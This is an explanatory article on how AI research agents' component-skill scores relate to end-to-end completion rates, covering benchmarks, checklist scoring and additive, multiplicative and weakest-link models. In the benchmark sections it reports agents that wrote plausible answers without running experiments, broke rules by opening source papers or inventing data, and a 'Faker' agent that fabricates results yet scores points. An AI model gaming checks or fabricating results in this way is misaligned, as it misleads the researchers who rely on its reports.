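# How component-skill scores combine into end-to-end research ability

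## What component scores and end-to-end scores measure

Machine learning research consists largely of experiments. Someone has an idea for a better training method, builds it, compares it with existing methods and reports the difference. AI systems now do a good deal of this work, and evaluators score them on it in two ways. Component scores measure single skills, such as designing an experiment, writing its code or analysing its results. End-to-end scores measure whether a system can take a research question through every step to a finished result. Tests of single skills are usually easier to build and more plentiful, so people often have to use component scores to estimate how close AI is to doing research alone.

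That reasoning can go wrong by a wide margin. In *ARE-bench*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) took 75 requests that researchers had made to AI systems during their own projects, listed the conditions a good response to each would have to meet, and tested seven models on them. The best model, GPT-6.1-Sol, met about 93% of the conditions, but in the same runs it met all of them on only 66% of the tasks. Someone who saw only the 93% might leave the model to work unattended, not expecting to have to correct about a third of what it delivered. Each request was also only one step in a larger project, such as repairing a training program, so even the 66% doesn't estimate how often the model would finish a whole project.

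### The stages of a research project

Lin and colleagues divide research into seven stages. For example, a student might suspect that a small language model, a program that learns to predict text, would do as well with a well-chosen half of its training data. In the survey stage, the student looks for earlier work on choosing data, checks whether anyone has already tested the idea, and turns the suspicion into a hypothesis that an experiment could refute. In the design stage, the student plans to compare the chosen half with a random half, decides how to measure accuracy and how many times to repeat the experiment, and estimates how much computing it will need. The data and environment stage covers getting the text, checking its quality, setting some aside for testing, and installing the software. In the code stage, the student writes the selection method, the training program, and tests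 for both. During execution, the student launches the training runs, watches them, and finds out why any crashed. In the analysis stage, the student calculates the difference in results between the two halves, estimates its uncertainty, and judges how widely the conclusion applies. In the writing stage, the student writes the paper, replies to its reviewers, and prepares the files others need to repeat the work.

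The boundaries between components are partly a matter of convention. Lin and colleagues count the repair of a defect that turns up during a run as execution, so their code score leaves out much of what a programmer would call coding. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), a suite of more than 2,400 test problems, lists ideation, planning and experiment design as separate steps. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after a United States database of occupations and their tasks, divides the work of a leading AI company much more finely, into six categories and over sixty tasks. Some of these, like keeping a large cluster of chips healthy, would hardly arise in a student's project. Epoch split a task wherever it thought AI might automate the parts at very different times. That rule is sensible for tracking automation, but other divisions are possible, and an inference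 from component scores to end-to-end ability should not change merely because the same project is divided into sixty parts instead of seven.

Evaluators also obtain component scores in two ways. Bragg and colleagues test literature understanding, coding and execution, and data analysis separately, alongside their end-to-end tasks. In a separate data analysis test, the agent receives a dataset that someone else has prepared, so its own earlier mistakes can't affect the result. Lin and colleagues instead group each task's conditions by stage and count how often a model meets the conditions for each stage. An analysis score obtained this way can be lowered by a badly built experiment earlier in the task. A score from a separate test is therefore a more optimistic guide to how well an agent handles that stage within a project.

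### Agents and scaffolds

The system being tested is always an agent, which is a language model inside software called a scaffold. The model by itself only turns text into more text. The scaffold lets it open files, run programs and keep a record of what it did earlier.

*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes the basic mechanism as a loop. The scaffold sends the model a prompt, and the model answers with an action, such as a command that starts a training run. The scaffold carries out the command and puts the result into the next prompt. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or the run hits a limit on time or cost. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) lists many further choices around the loop: which tools the model has, how the scaffold manages its memory, what it may do without permission, and what happens when a step fails.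 Many recent papers call all of this the "harness", and some keep "scaffold" for the part that developers assemble before the run begins.

These choices affect scores substantially. Gertler and colleagues report that on CORE-Bench, a test in which agents reproduce the results of published papers, GPT-4o solved 21.5% of the hard tasks in a scaffold built for the benchmark and 6.7% in a general one. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports a similar effect for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on the programming test SWE-bench Pro in one scaffold and 55.4% in another. A score therefore measures a model and its scaffold together, and combining a coding score from one scaffold with an analysis score from another gives an estimate for an agent that nobody has run.

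### Checklists and the two completion rates

Research tasks rarely have a single right answer that a program could check results against. Evaluators instead use a rubric, a written list of what a good result must contain, and many now write it as a checklist of yes-or-no items. In one *ARE-bench* task, the agent has to revive a stalled training run for a program that matches photographs to three-dimensional scenes. The checklist for this task has twenty items, including that the training and evaluation data follow the dataset's official split, that the saved model can be loaded and trained further, and that the report claims no more than the evidence supports. The items specify outcomes, so the agent can choose its own method. The agent does not see the checklist, but the request states some of the requirements and a competent researcher could infer the rest.

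A checker then has to give the verdicts. It may be a person, an automatic test, a numerical measure or, as in this case, another language model that reads the delivered files item by item.

Two figures summarize the verdicts. The item pass rate is the share of required items the agent meets in each task, averaged over all tasks, so it gives partial credit. The full completion rate is the share of tasks in which the agent meets every required item, so a task with one miss counts the same as a task with ten.

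Suppose that the student hands the data-selection experiment to an agent, with this checklist:

| Item | Met? |
|---|---|
| 1. The program selects data by the method described | Yes |
| 2. The comparison half is random and of equal size | Yes |
| 3. Both models train for the same number of steps | Yes |
| 4. No test text appears in the training data | No |
| 5. Each condition has three repeats | Yes |
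| 6. All runs finish and leave logs | Yes |
| 7. The accuracy figures cover the whole test set | Yes |
| 8. The report gives the uncertainty of the difference | Yes |
| 9. The conclusion agrees with the figures | Yes |
| 10. One command repeats the whole experiment | Yes |

The agent meets nine of the ten items, so its item pass rate is 90% and its full completion rate is zero. The full completion rate is fairer here, because if test texts have leaked into the training data, the accuracy figures partly measure memory and the comparison may be worthless however well the agent did the rest. If the agent had missed item 10 instead, both rates would be the same, but the finding would stand and the student could write the missing command in a few minutes. Neither rate reflects how much an item matters. The full completion rate is also more sensitive to checker errors, since one wrong "no" removes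 a tenth of this task's item score but all of its completion score.

Across several tasks, agents with the same item pass rate can have different task completion rates, depending on how their misses are distributed. Suppose two agents each attempt five tasks of ten items. The first meets 10, 10, 9, 9 and 8 items, and the second meets 10, 10, 10, 10 and 6. Both meet 46 of 50 items, a pass rate of 92%. The first agent meets every item in only two tasks, so its completion rate is 40%. The second agent's misses all fall in one task, so it completes the other four, or 80%.

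If every task has n items and the item pass rate is p, the full completion rate lies between 1 − n(1 − p), or zero if that is negative, and p. This is because an incomplete task misses at least one item and at most all n, so the share of incomplete tasks lies between 1 − p and n(1 − p). With ten items and p at 92%, the completion rate could be anywhere from 20% to 92%. *ARE-bench* has about sixteen items per task, and if all its tasks had that length, an item pass rate of 93% would be compatible with any completion rate from zero to 93%. The observed completion rate was 66% because the misses were mostly spread thinly across runs. Of the model's 76 failed runs, 47 missed only one or two items.

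Other tests report the same two scores under different names. *FrontierChallenge* (2026), which covers 97 scientific tasks, reports an "Average Score" that gives partial credit and a "Pass Rate" that counts only tasks scoring at least 99.9 out of 100. The threshold is slightly below 100 to allow for small variations when three verdicts are averaged. The paper uses the Pass Rate as its main measure and treats the Average Score as a rough description, because the rubrics differ so much between tasks that a point on one may not be worth the same as a point on another.

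### Probability, quality and speed

A score can be a probability of success, a grade of quality or a speed. For example, *Section 2* of an online summary of Anthropic's evaluations of its model Claude Mythos Preview has a table of results from several tests of automated AI research. It includes a pass rate of 77.2% on a compiler task, a forecasting error of 4.55, where lower is better, and a speedup of 399 times on a low-level programming task. Averaging these numbers would be meaningless, so one has to know what kind of quantity each score is before combining them.

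A full completion rate is a probability of success, at least for tasks like those in the test. The "time horizon", the best-known measure from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, is also based on a probability of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A success rate therefore depends partly on chance and partly on which tasks the agent can do at all. Under certain conditions, one can multiply the probabilities of successive steps to get the probability of completing them all. An item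 pass rate does not fit that calculation directly, because it is the average share of a job done and does not determine how often the whole job succeeds.

Grades of quality put work in order, but they are not probabilities. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) had agents attempt the research behind two papers. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the attempts on a conference scale from 1, "Strong Reject", to 6, "Strong Accept", and gave one a 2 and the other a 1. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes an automated reviewer that grades papers separately for soundness, presentation and contribution, and overall from 1 to 10. A 4 on such a scale is not twice as good as a 2, and the product of a grade for soundness and a grade for presentation has no clear meaning. To get a probability from grades, someone has to set a threshold and consider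 the chance of reaching it. People surveyed for the first study estimated the chance of a "weak accept" or better, and their median answer was 30%.

Speed combines differently, because the times of successive steps add up. Suppose a project takes 20 hours, ten of them coding, and an agent makes the coding five times as fast. The project now takes 12 hours, so it goes about 1.7 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double its speed. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI tools made them three times as fast, while their median estimates of the gain in the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR explains that people take on extra jobs that take little effort with AI, such as making an interactive display of their data, and that they would otherwise have skipped. Even the lower estimates may be too high, since people in an earlier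 METR study overestimated the effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. The speedup of 399 times in Anthropic's table measures the quality of the agent's finished program, specifically how fast it runs, and not how quickly the research got done.

An evaluator could easily find that an agent solves 90% of coding tasks, scores 3 out of 6 for its experiment designs and analyses data in a third of the usual time. The question is what those component scores imply about whether the agent would finish a project and whether the result would be any good.

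## Three ways of combining skills: averaging, multiplying and taking the weakest

Suppose an agent is tested on each skill separately and succeeds at 95% of coding tasks, 90% of execution tasks, 90% of writing tasks, 85% of analysis tasks and 30% of experiment design tasks. Estimating how often it would finish a whole project requires a rule for combining these five success rates, and three rules are common.

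The additive model takes a weighted average. If s₁ to sₙ are the scores for n components, and the weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1 and express how much each component counts, then overall ability is

Y = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

With equal weights, this agent gets 0.78. The multiplicative model takes the product of the success rates:

Y = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

Here that is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.30, or about 0.20. The weakest-link model takes the lowest score and ignores the rest:

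Y = min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

Taking the weakest score gives 0.30. Depending on the rule, the same test results could mean that an agent finishes almost four projects in five or only one in five.

If a project succeeds only when every component does, the average of 0.78 can't be the agent's full completion rate. An agent that gets the experiment design right in 30% of projects can't finish more than 30% of them, however well it codes. The average may still be a fair summary of the agent's skills.

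### What an improvement is worth

The models also disagree about which improvements matter. The table shows the effect of several changes to this agent.

| Change to the agent | Mean | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Experiment design rises from 0.30 to 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Coding rises from 0.95 to 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Experiment design rises from 0.30 to 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
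| Experiment design rises from 0.30 to 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

Doubling the design score doubles both the product and the minimum, but adds only 0.06 to the mean. Raising the coding score to its maximum changes the result very little under any of the models. This comparison slightly favors design, because its score rises by 30 points and coding's by only five. A five-point rise in either score raises the mean by the same amount, but the product gains about three times as much from design, because a gain in one score is multiplied by all the others. The other four scores multiply to 0.65 for design, but to only 0.21 for coding, because they then include the low design score.

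The last row shows what would happen if experiment design were solved completely. Under the weakest-link model, the agent would reach 0.85, limited by analysis. Under the multiplicative model, it would still fail about a third of its projects, because four fairly reliable steps must all succeed. Two people can therefore agree that design is the bottleneck but disagree considerably about how much solving it would help.

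### One formula for all three

The three models are closely related. Mathematicians have a general kind of average called the power mean:

Y = (w₁s₁ʳ + w₂s₂ʳ + … + wₙsₙʳ)^(1/r)

The exponent r determines how much the low scores count. At r = 1 the formula is the ordinary weighted average.

The formula is undefined at r = 0, because it contains 1/r, but as r approaches zero it approaches the geometric mean, s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × … × sₙ^wₙ. For r close to zero, sʳ is approximately 1 + r ln s, so the sum in the brackets is approximately 1 plus r times the weighted average of the scores' logarithms. In the limit, raising this sum to the power 1/r gives e to the power of that average, which is the geometric mean.

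As r goes towards minus infinity, the power mean approaches the lowest score, because a large negative power turns small numbers into very large ones. With r = −10, the design score of 0.30 becomes about 169,000, while the analysis score of 0.85 becomes about 5. The sum is then almost entirely the design term, and taking the root brings it back to roughly 0.30. For the five scores above, the power mean is 0.78 at r = 1, 0.72 near r = 0, 0.64 at r = −1 (the harmonic mean), 0.35 at r = −10, and 0.30 in the limit. A large positive r brings the power mean close to the best score.

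The multiplicative model fits into this family only loosely. With equal weights, the geometric mean is the nth root of the product, so the two always rank agents in the same order if the components are the same. But the geometric mean is an average. If every score is 0.95, the geometric mean is 0.95 for any number of components, whereas the product is 0.70 with seven components and 0.05 with sixty. The multiplicative model uses the product because the chance of getting through a series of steps falls as the series gets longer. Unlike an average, the product can also be lower than the lowest score, as it is here.

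The product of the scores should stay about the same however finely evaluators divide a project, because smaller steps should be easier to get right. Seven steps at 95% give about the same product as sixty steps at 99.4%, and an agent that scored 95% on each of the sixty would be much worse. The weakest-link score is more sensitive to how the work is divided. Suppose that experiment design consists of two independent halves, each with a success rate of 55%. Scoring the halves separately leaves the product at about 0.20 but raises the minimum from 0.30 to 0.55, although the agent is the same.

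A score of zero causes a different problem, because it makes the geometric mean zero however high the other scores are. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) applied power means to language models' scores on ten cognitive abilities, and called r the "compensability exponent". GPT-5 scored 58% by the arithmetic mean, 16% by the geometric mean and 0% by the harmonic mean. It had a zero for storing long-term memories, so its geometric mean should also have been zero. It came out as 16% because the zero was replaced with a tiny constant so that the formula would still work, and a constant a thousand times larger would have doubled the result.

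Fourati's preferred measure averages the results for all values of r from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 24%. Fourati supports this measure by noting that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult reasoning test, and that these scores are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because an easier reasoning test would have supported a higher value of r. Testing how skills combine requires results on tasks that use those skills together.

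### Where strengths make up for weaknesses

People who design psychological and educational tests faced a similar choice long before there were AI agents to score. Many test questions need more than one ability. An arithmetic problem told as a story, for instance, needs both reading and calculation. In what test theorists call a compensatory model, the chance of a correct answer depends on a weighted sum of the abilities:

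P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d))

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the pupil's reading and arithmetic abilities, a₁ and a₂ are how much each matters for the question, and d is how easy the question is. A pupil who reads badly but is excellent at arithmetic can do as well as one who is average at both, perhaps by guessing from the numbers what the question is. In a noncompensatory model, the pupil must both understand the story and do the sum. If the pupil has a 0.9 chance of understanding the story and a 0.5 chance of doing the sum, the chance of a correct answer is the product, 0.45. Even perfect reading would raise it only to 0.5.

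The additive model is the simplest compensatory model. It would hold in research only if each component contributed something on its own and improving one helped by the same amount however good or bad the others were. Some engineering work comes close to this. An agent trying to bring a model's error rate below a certain level may succeed with cleaner data, a better architecture or more careful tuning, so one that is weak at designing architectures but very good with data can still reach the goal. Even here the additive model has limits, because a training program that doesn't run produces nothing to improve.

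A controlled experiment is a poor fit, as the leaked test texts in the checklist example showed. A well-written report may even do harm there by making a worthless result more convincing.

The average is also appropriate when an agent does separate jobs instead of whole projects. Suppose a laboratory gives an agent jobs like writing a script or summarizing papers, and its staff check the results and do everything else. The share of jobs that the agent does well is then exactly the average of its component scores, weighted by how often each kind of job comes up. An agent with a mean of 0.78 could be very useful to this laboratory and still be unable to do its research alone.

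### Where every step has to succeed

William Shockley, who won a Nobel Prize for the invention of the transistor, applied the multiplicative model to scientists in a 1957 paper, *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*. He wanted to explain why a few researchers publish so much more than their colleagues. An ecologist's blog post, *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers*, goes through his explanation. To publish a paper, a scientist has to:

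1. think of a good problem
2. work on it
3. recognize a worthwhile result
4. decide when to stop and write it up
5. write adequately
6. learn from criticism
7. submit the paper to a journal
8. keep making changes if the journal wants them

If a scientist must get past all eight hurdles, the rate of publication should be proportional to the product of the chances of passing each one. Someone 50% better than average at every hurdle would then publish about 26 times (1.5⁸) as much as the average scientist.

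This would also explain why the distribution is so lopsided. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve. The logarithms of publication rates should therefore roughly follow a bell curve, and the rates themselves should have a long tail of very productive people. The blog post concludes that it is better to be reasonably good at everything than brilliant at some hurdles and terrible at others. A reader commented that collaborators can get each other past their weak hurdles. Likewise, the agent with a design score of 0.30 might do well if a person designed its experiments.

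The physicist Clarence Zener tried to estimate how many factors there are. In *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity*, Zener (1968) assumed that each factor is equally likely to have any value between zero and some maximum. The average of one factor is then half its maximum, and the average product of n independent factors is 1/2ⁿ of the maximum product. Shockley's data included 161 researchers at Los Alamos. They had published 258 papers in four years, but more than a third of them had published none. Zener found that a product of three factors matched the shape of this distribution well. In *Statistical Theories of Success*, Zener (1970) repeated the analysis on 6,891 authors listed in *Chemical Abstracts*. Excluding the first paper that put each author on the list, the most productive author had published about 149 times the average. Seven factors allow a maximum of only 2⁷, or 128, times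 the average, so Zener settled on eight. The eight-factor curve fitted the data better than the bell curve of logarithms.

Shockley also had eight factors, but this seems to be a coincidence. Zener's eight were three personal qualities, four features of the working environment, and the overlap between an author's field and the journal's coverage. The shape of a curve can suggest how many factors there are, but not what they are. Even the number is doubtful, since Zener calculated that two perfectly correlated factors would look like about 1.6 independent ones. Successful scientists also attract more money and staff, which help them succeed again, and this may be another reason why a few people have enormous output. These explanations were hard to tell apart because neither analysis used separate measurements of the scientists' abilities, whereas evaluators can measure an AI agent's component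 skills directly.

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) presents an economic version of the model. It starts from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made one kind, the O-rings, malfunction. Kremer describes production as a series of tasks and defines a worker's skill, q, as the expected share of the product's full value that remains after the worker has done a task. Expected output is proportional to all the workers' q's multiplied together, times terms for capital and the number of tasks. Kremer assumes that mistakes are independent and that extra workers can't make up for low skill, so two mediocre chefs can't do the work of one good one.

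A q of 0.95 can mean either that the worker has a 5% chance of ruining the product or that the worker always reduces its value by 5%. Under this definition, quality scores can be multiplied with probabilities if they represent shares of value. Reviewers' grades don't represent shares of value, so they can't be used this way.

Under this model, small differences in skill produce large differences in output. With twenty tasks, workers with a skill of 0.95 retain about 36% of the full value, and workers with a skill of 0.90 only about 12%. Kremer also uses the model to explain why good workers tend to work together. Suppose two firms each need two workers, and the four people available have skills of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. If the two best work together, the firms produce 0.81 and 0.25, for a total of 1.06. If each firm has one of each, both produce 0.45, for a total of 0.90. A good worker is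 worth more to a firm whose other workers are good, so that firm will offer higher pay. Kremer suggests that this is partly why secretaries at major law firms earn more than secretaries at small local ones. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) extend the same reasoning to jobs in which machines take over some of the tasks.

The matching argument also applies to the skills of a single agent. Under the multiplicative model, raising an agent's analysis score from 0.8 to 0.9 adds nine percentage points to its completion rate if it gets through everything else 90% of the time, but only three if it gets through everything else 30% of the time. The same improvement on a component test therefore raises the completion rate more in an agent that is already good at the rest. As a result, several years of steady gains on component tests could have little visible effect on completion rates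 at first and then a large one.

Multiplying skill scores can be much stricter when the scores are success rates than when they are productivities. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, represent scientific productivity as the product of a team's productivity in generating questions, generating ideas, designing tests and carrying them out. These productivities have no upper limit, so doubling productivity in designing tests exactly makes up for halving it in carrying them out. Success rates can't go above 1, so an agent that already codes correctly 95% of the time can raise its completion rate by at most about a twentieth through better coding, which is too little to make up for poor experiment design.

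Multiplying success rates is right only if research consists of necessary steps that each either succeed or fail, with one attempt at each and no chance of repair. Failure at one step must also not change the chance of failure at another, and each component score must reflect the kind of input the step gets during a project, which is often messier than in a separate test. A training run that a laboratory can afford only once comes close to meeting these conditions, if its flaws don't show until it has finished. Someone has to prepare the data, choose the settings, write the program and set up the evaluation, and one bad mistake in any of these wastes the run. But when an agent tunes a small model on a single chip, a crash loses only a few minutes and the agent can read the error message and try again, so multiplying its first-attempt success rates would make it look much worse than it is.

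### Where one step sets the limit

In *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, Charles Jones (2010) asks why incomes in the richest countries are more than fifty times those in the poorest. Part of Jones's answer is that a business needs many different inputs that can't easily replace each other. Knowing how to make socks is of little use to a manufacturer who can't import knitting machines, get thread or rely on the electricity supply. Jones combines the inputs with a power mean and argues that r is probably negative, so that the scarcest inputs matter most. The weakest-link model is the extreme case, in which only the scarcest input matters. Economists who study research have also adopted this approach, including Benjamin Jones (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*.

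Charles Jones presents Kremer's theory as an example of this extreme case, but it fits in only one respect. In Kremer's model, a firm can't make up for a missing task by doing more of another, so the quantities of tasks follow the weakest-link rule. The workers' skills, however, multiply, so output rises when the second-worst worker improves. If only the worst worker counted, output would stay the same.

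Jones also found that weak links often have smaller effects than one might expect, because there is usually some way to substitute one thing for another. This could well be true of AI agents. An agent that is poor at experiment design might use time it saved on coding to produce twenty designs and compare them. If evaluators give it the same fixed budget for every component, its design score will understate how well it could design experiments when free to put its effort where it is most needed.

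The weakest-link model describes the output of a research pipeline very well. Suppose a laboratory's agents can design 200 small experiments a week, write the code for 120, run 15 with the chips available, and analyse 90. If all the stages work at the same time, the laboratory completes 15 experiments a week. Doubling the number of chips would double that output, whereas faster coding would only lengthen the queue for the chips.

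Taking the minimum usually gives the wrong probability of completing a single project. An agent that scores 0.30 on all five components has the same minimum as one that scores 0.30 on design and about 0.90 on the other four, but the first agent faces five difficult steps instead of one. The minimum would be correct only if failures overlapped completely, so that every project with a good design also succeeded at the other four steps.

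### Data that would distinguish the models

To find out which model is right for a given kind of research, an evaluator needs component scores and completion rates for the same agents, in the same scaffolds, on projects of similar difficulty. Some of those agents also need to have uneven skills, like two of the three in this table. If an agent has the same score on every component, every power mean equals that score, so its results can't show which value of r is correct.

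| Agent | Component scores | Mean | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.80 on all five | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Uneven | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 0.70, 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Poor | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

Under the additive model, the even and uneven agents should do equally well on whole projects. Under the weakest-link model, the uneven agent should do no better than the poor one. Under the multiplicative model, all three agents should perform differently, and the poor agent should finish hardly any projects.

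A few dozen projects would be enough to tell a completion rate of 80% from one of 30%. Telling 33% from 21% would take about 220 projects for each agent, more than the 75 tasks in *ARE-bench*. This assumes that the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level and gives the agents separate sets of projects.

Uneven agents may also be hard to find. Fourati notes that people who do well in one broad mental ability tend to do well in the others. If that also holds for the research skills of AI agents, most of them will resemble the even agent or the poor one. Evaluators could create uneven agents, for example by having a weaker model design the experiments while a stronger one does everything else. They could then measure how much improving the design helps when the other components are good and when they are bad. Under the additive model, the effect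 would be the same in both cases, while under the multiplicative model it would be proportional to the product of the other scores.

Evaluators can also test the models by varying the length of the project. If they add necessary steps that are as difficult as the existing ones, the mean and the minimum stay the same, but the product falls by the same proportion with each step. At 90% per step, a five-step project would succeed 59% of the time under the product model, and a ten-step project 35% of the time. This test works even for agents that are equally good at every skill, so it is the more practical way to distinguish the product from the other two models.

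Real completion rates may not match any of the three. If the agent with the design score of 0.30 finished half of its projects, that would be more than is possible when every step is necessary and gets only one attempt. The evaluator would have to find out whether the agent had noticed and repaired its bad designs, whether the projects had succeeded despite them, or whether the design test had been harder than the design work in the projects.

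## Measured gaps between partial and full completion of research tasks

Several benchmarks score the same research runs both in parts and as a whole, so the two scores can be compared for the same agent and tasks. The gap between them was large in every benchmark, partly because of the scoring rules.

### Experiments taken from published papers

*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 461 tasks built from 51 papers presented in 2024 at NeurIPS and ICLR, two leading machine learning conferences. The agent receives a research question, an outline of the method, and the paper's code with the relevant scripts removed. It has to design the experiment, write the missing code, run it and draw a conclusion. Each task's answer key comes from the paper and its original code, and has about 28 separately gradable parts. A language model compares the agent's work with the key, and a separate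 program runs the agent's code in a clean environment.

The main results table has eight columns of scores. These are the results for three models in a scaffold called OpenHands, as percentages except in the last row:

| Column | Meaning | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Amazon Nova Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Share of the design criteria met | 18.4 | 16.0 | 18.2 |
| I | Share of the required parts of the program that are correct | 20.3 | 35.0 | 19.5 |
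| E | Share of programs that run | 15.0 | 33.2 | 26.8 |
| I·E | Program both suits the task and runs | 2.9 | 14.9 | 0.0 |
| C | Correctness of the conclusion | 21.0 | 13.4 | 15.7 |
| All✓ | Design, program and conclusion all fully correct | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| All·E✓ | The same, and the program runs | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| #E | Number of tasks in which the evaluators ran the code | 420 | 235 | 56 |

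Kon and colleagues summarize the results as 20–35% on individual aspects and 0.5% for complete experiments that run. The 35% is Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score for implementation, while the 0.5% is the completion rate of a different agent, o3-mini, which scored only 15–21% on the four separate aspects. Both agents almost never finished. The successes, about two tasks out of 420 for o3-mini and one out of 235 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are too few to tell which was better.

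The two rows for complete tasks aren't fully comparable either. Running the code took a long time, so the evaluators did it for only some of the tasks. They left out runs that had broken the rules, for example by opening the original paper or inventing data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's completion rate on the reinforcement learning tasks is 2.0% without the requirement that the program runs and 3.0% with it. Adding a requirement can't increase the number of successes, so the second figure must be a percentage of fewer tasks.

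The I·E row shows that a single component score can be misleading. Nova Pro's code ran in 26.8% of the tasks checked, and an evaluator who only read the code would have given it 19.5%, but none of the programs that ran did what the task required. Kon and colleagues also found that agents in OpenHands often wrote plausible answers without running the experiment, which raised their partial scores.

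Another analysis added the requirements one at a time and averaged the results over the agents. The score was 20.6% when a run only had to obey the rules, 3.7% when the design and conclusion also had to be correct, 0.4% when the program had to be correct too, and 0.2% when it also had to run. Requiring a correct design and conclusion lowered the score by the most percentage points, but requiring a correct program removed a larger share of the remaining score, about nine tenths compared with four fifths. Adding the requirements in a different order would have changed the size of each fall, so this analysis can't identify the bottleneck.

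These models are long out of date, and their component scores were low. An agent that does most parts of a task well is a more interesting case for estimating research ability.

### Projects with a checklist

AstaBench contains two end-to-end tests, each with 40 tasks in AI and language processing. The agent receives a research question and detailed instructions for investigating it, and must deliver a report, its code, and the files the code produced. In one task, the question is whether a program recognizes emotions in a conversation better when it selects relevant background knowledge as the conversation proceeds than when it uses a fixed selection. The agent must build both versions, compare their accuracy over several runs, and test whether the difference is statistically significant.

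AI systems generated the ideas for these tasks from highly cited papers, and experts discarded or repaired the infeasible ones. For the easier test, E2E-Bench, an automatic step also simplified the ideas. E2E-Bench-Hard skips this step, so its tasks require more comparisons, measurements and analyses. A language model checks every item against the report, the code and the other files, so a result without a supporting experiment should not count.

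In 2025, Bragg and colleagues found that agents met up to about 70% of the items on average, but the best end-to-end agent, Asta Panda with Claude Sonnet 4, completed 1% of the tasks. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard*, cite a table from Bragg and colleagues' paper in which Asta Panda and one other agent scored 3% on the hard tasks and all the others scored zero. Both of Asta Panda's figures may come from a single completed task, since one success in 40 tasks is 2.5%, which rounds to 3%, and one in the 80 tasks of both tests is 1.25%, which rounds to 1%.

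An item pass rate of 70% is also less impressive than it sounds, because an agent can score well above zero without doing any research. Bragg and colleagues tested an agent called Faker, which asks a language model to make up the report, code and data. It scored 25.4% on the hard tasks, so the checks on the files don't catch every fabrication.

Li and colleagues reported on their own system, Qiushi Engine, which plans experiments, runs and repairs them, and checks the results against the code. Using DeepSeek V4 Pro, it met 416 of the 507 required items, or 82%, but completed only four of the 40 tasks. It spent an average of 9.7 hours and about $15 on each hard task. On September 4, 2026, it ranked first on the official leaderboard with 81.6%, and the next system, which used Claude Opus 4.7, had 65.5%.

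Li and colleagues calculate that this 10% completion rate is about 3.3 times the earlier 3%. The difference between four finished tasks and one could easily be due to chance, so it is too small to support such a ratio. Qiushi Engine also used its own tools, and its team chose a working mode for each task. The lead in item pass rate is much better supported than the lead in completion.

In eight of the incomplete tasks, the agent missed exactly one required item. Each of these tasks scored at least 90%, and because no task had more than 17 required items, missing two would have brought the score down to 88% or less. If the agent had met those eight items, its overall item pass rate would have risen by less than two percentage points, to just under 84%, but it would have completed 12 tasks instead of four.

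The misses were concentrated in a few kinds of work:

| What was missing | Tasks affected |
|---|---|
| Repeated runs or statistical support | 16 |
| A core part of the method, often one that needed an outside model or dataset | 11 |
| A required measurement | 10 |
| An ablation or sensitivity analysis | 8 |
| The exact model that the task specified | 3 |

An ablation removes one part of a method to see how much that part contributes. Ablations and repeated runs usually come late in a project, after the main experiment works, and Li and colleagues suggest that the agent had often used up its budget by then. This can't be the whole explanation, since only three runs reached the step limit, and one of those had already met every item. The other 37 runs ended normally after the system's own final checks, but 34 of them still lacked something the task required.

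Dependence on outside resources caused some of the largest losses. One task involved extracting medication information from clinical text and specified two older models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The agent couldn't access either, so it also failed the items for comparing models of different sizes, repeating the runs and doing two statistical analyses. In all, it lost six of the 13 items. In another task, the agent stopped after only 13 steps. It had built the classification method it was supposed to test, but got no credit for measuring the method's accuracy.

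### Beating an existing method

A checklist can show that an agent did the required work, but a researcher usually also wants a method better than existing ones. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tests whether agents can produce one, using five papers from leading 2025 conferences. It removes each paper's new method from the code but keeps the data, the evaluation programs and the older methods used for comparison. The agent has to invent its own method and beat the older ones.

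The five tasks contain 39 sub-tasks, most of which apply the same method to another dataset or setting. Each task has one main sub-task. An agent using GPT-5 attempted every task three times, with a limit of 12 hours and $10 per run. It produced a valid result for the main sub-task in 12 of the 15 runs, but it beat the best older method on that sub-task in only one. On average it completed 26.5% of all sub-tasks, counting any valid result as completion, however poor.

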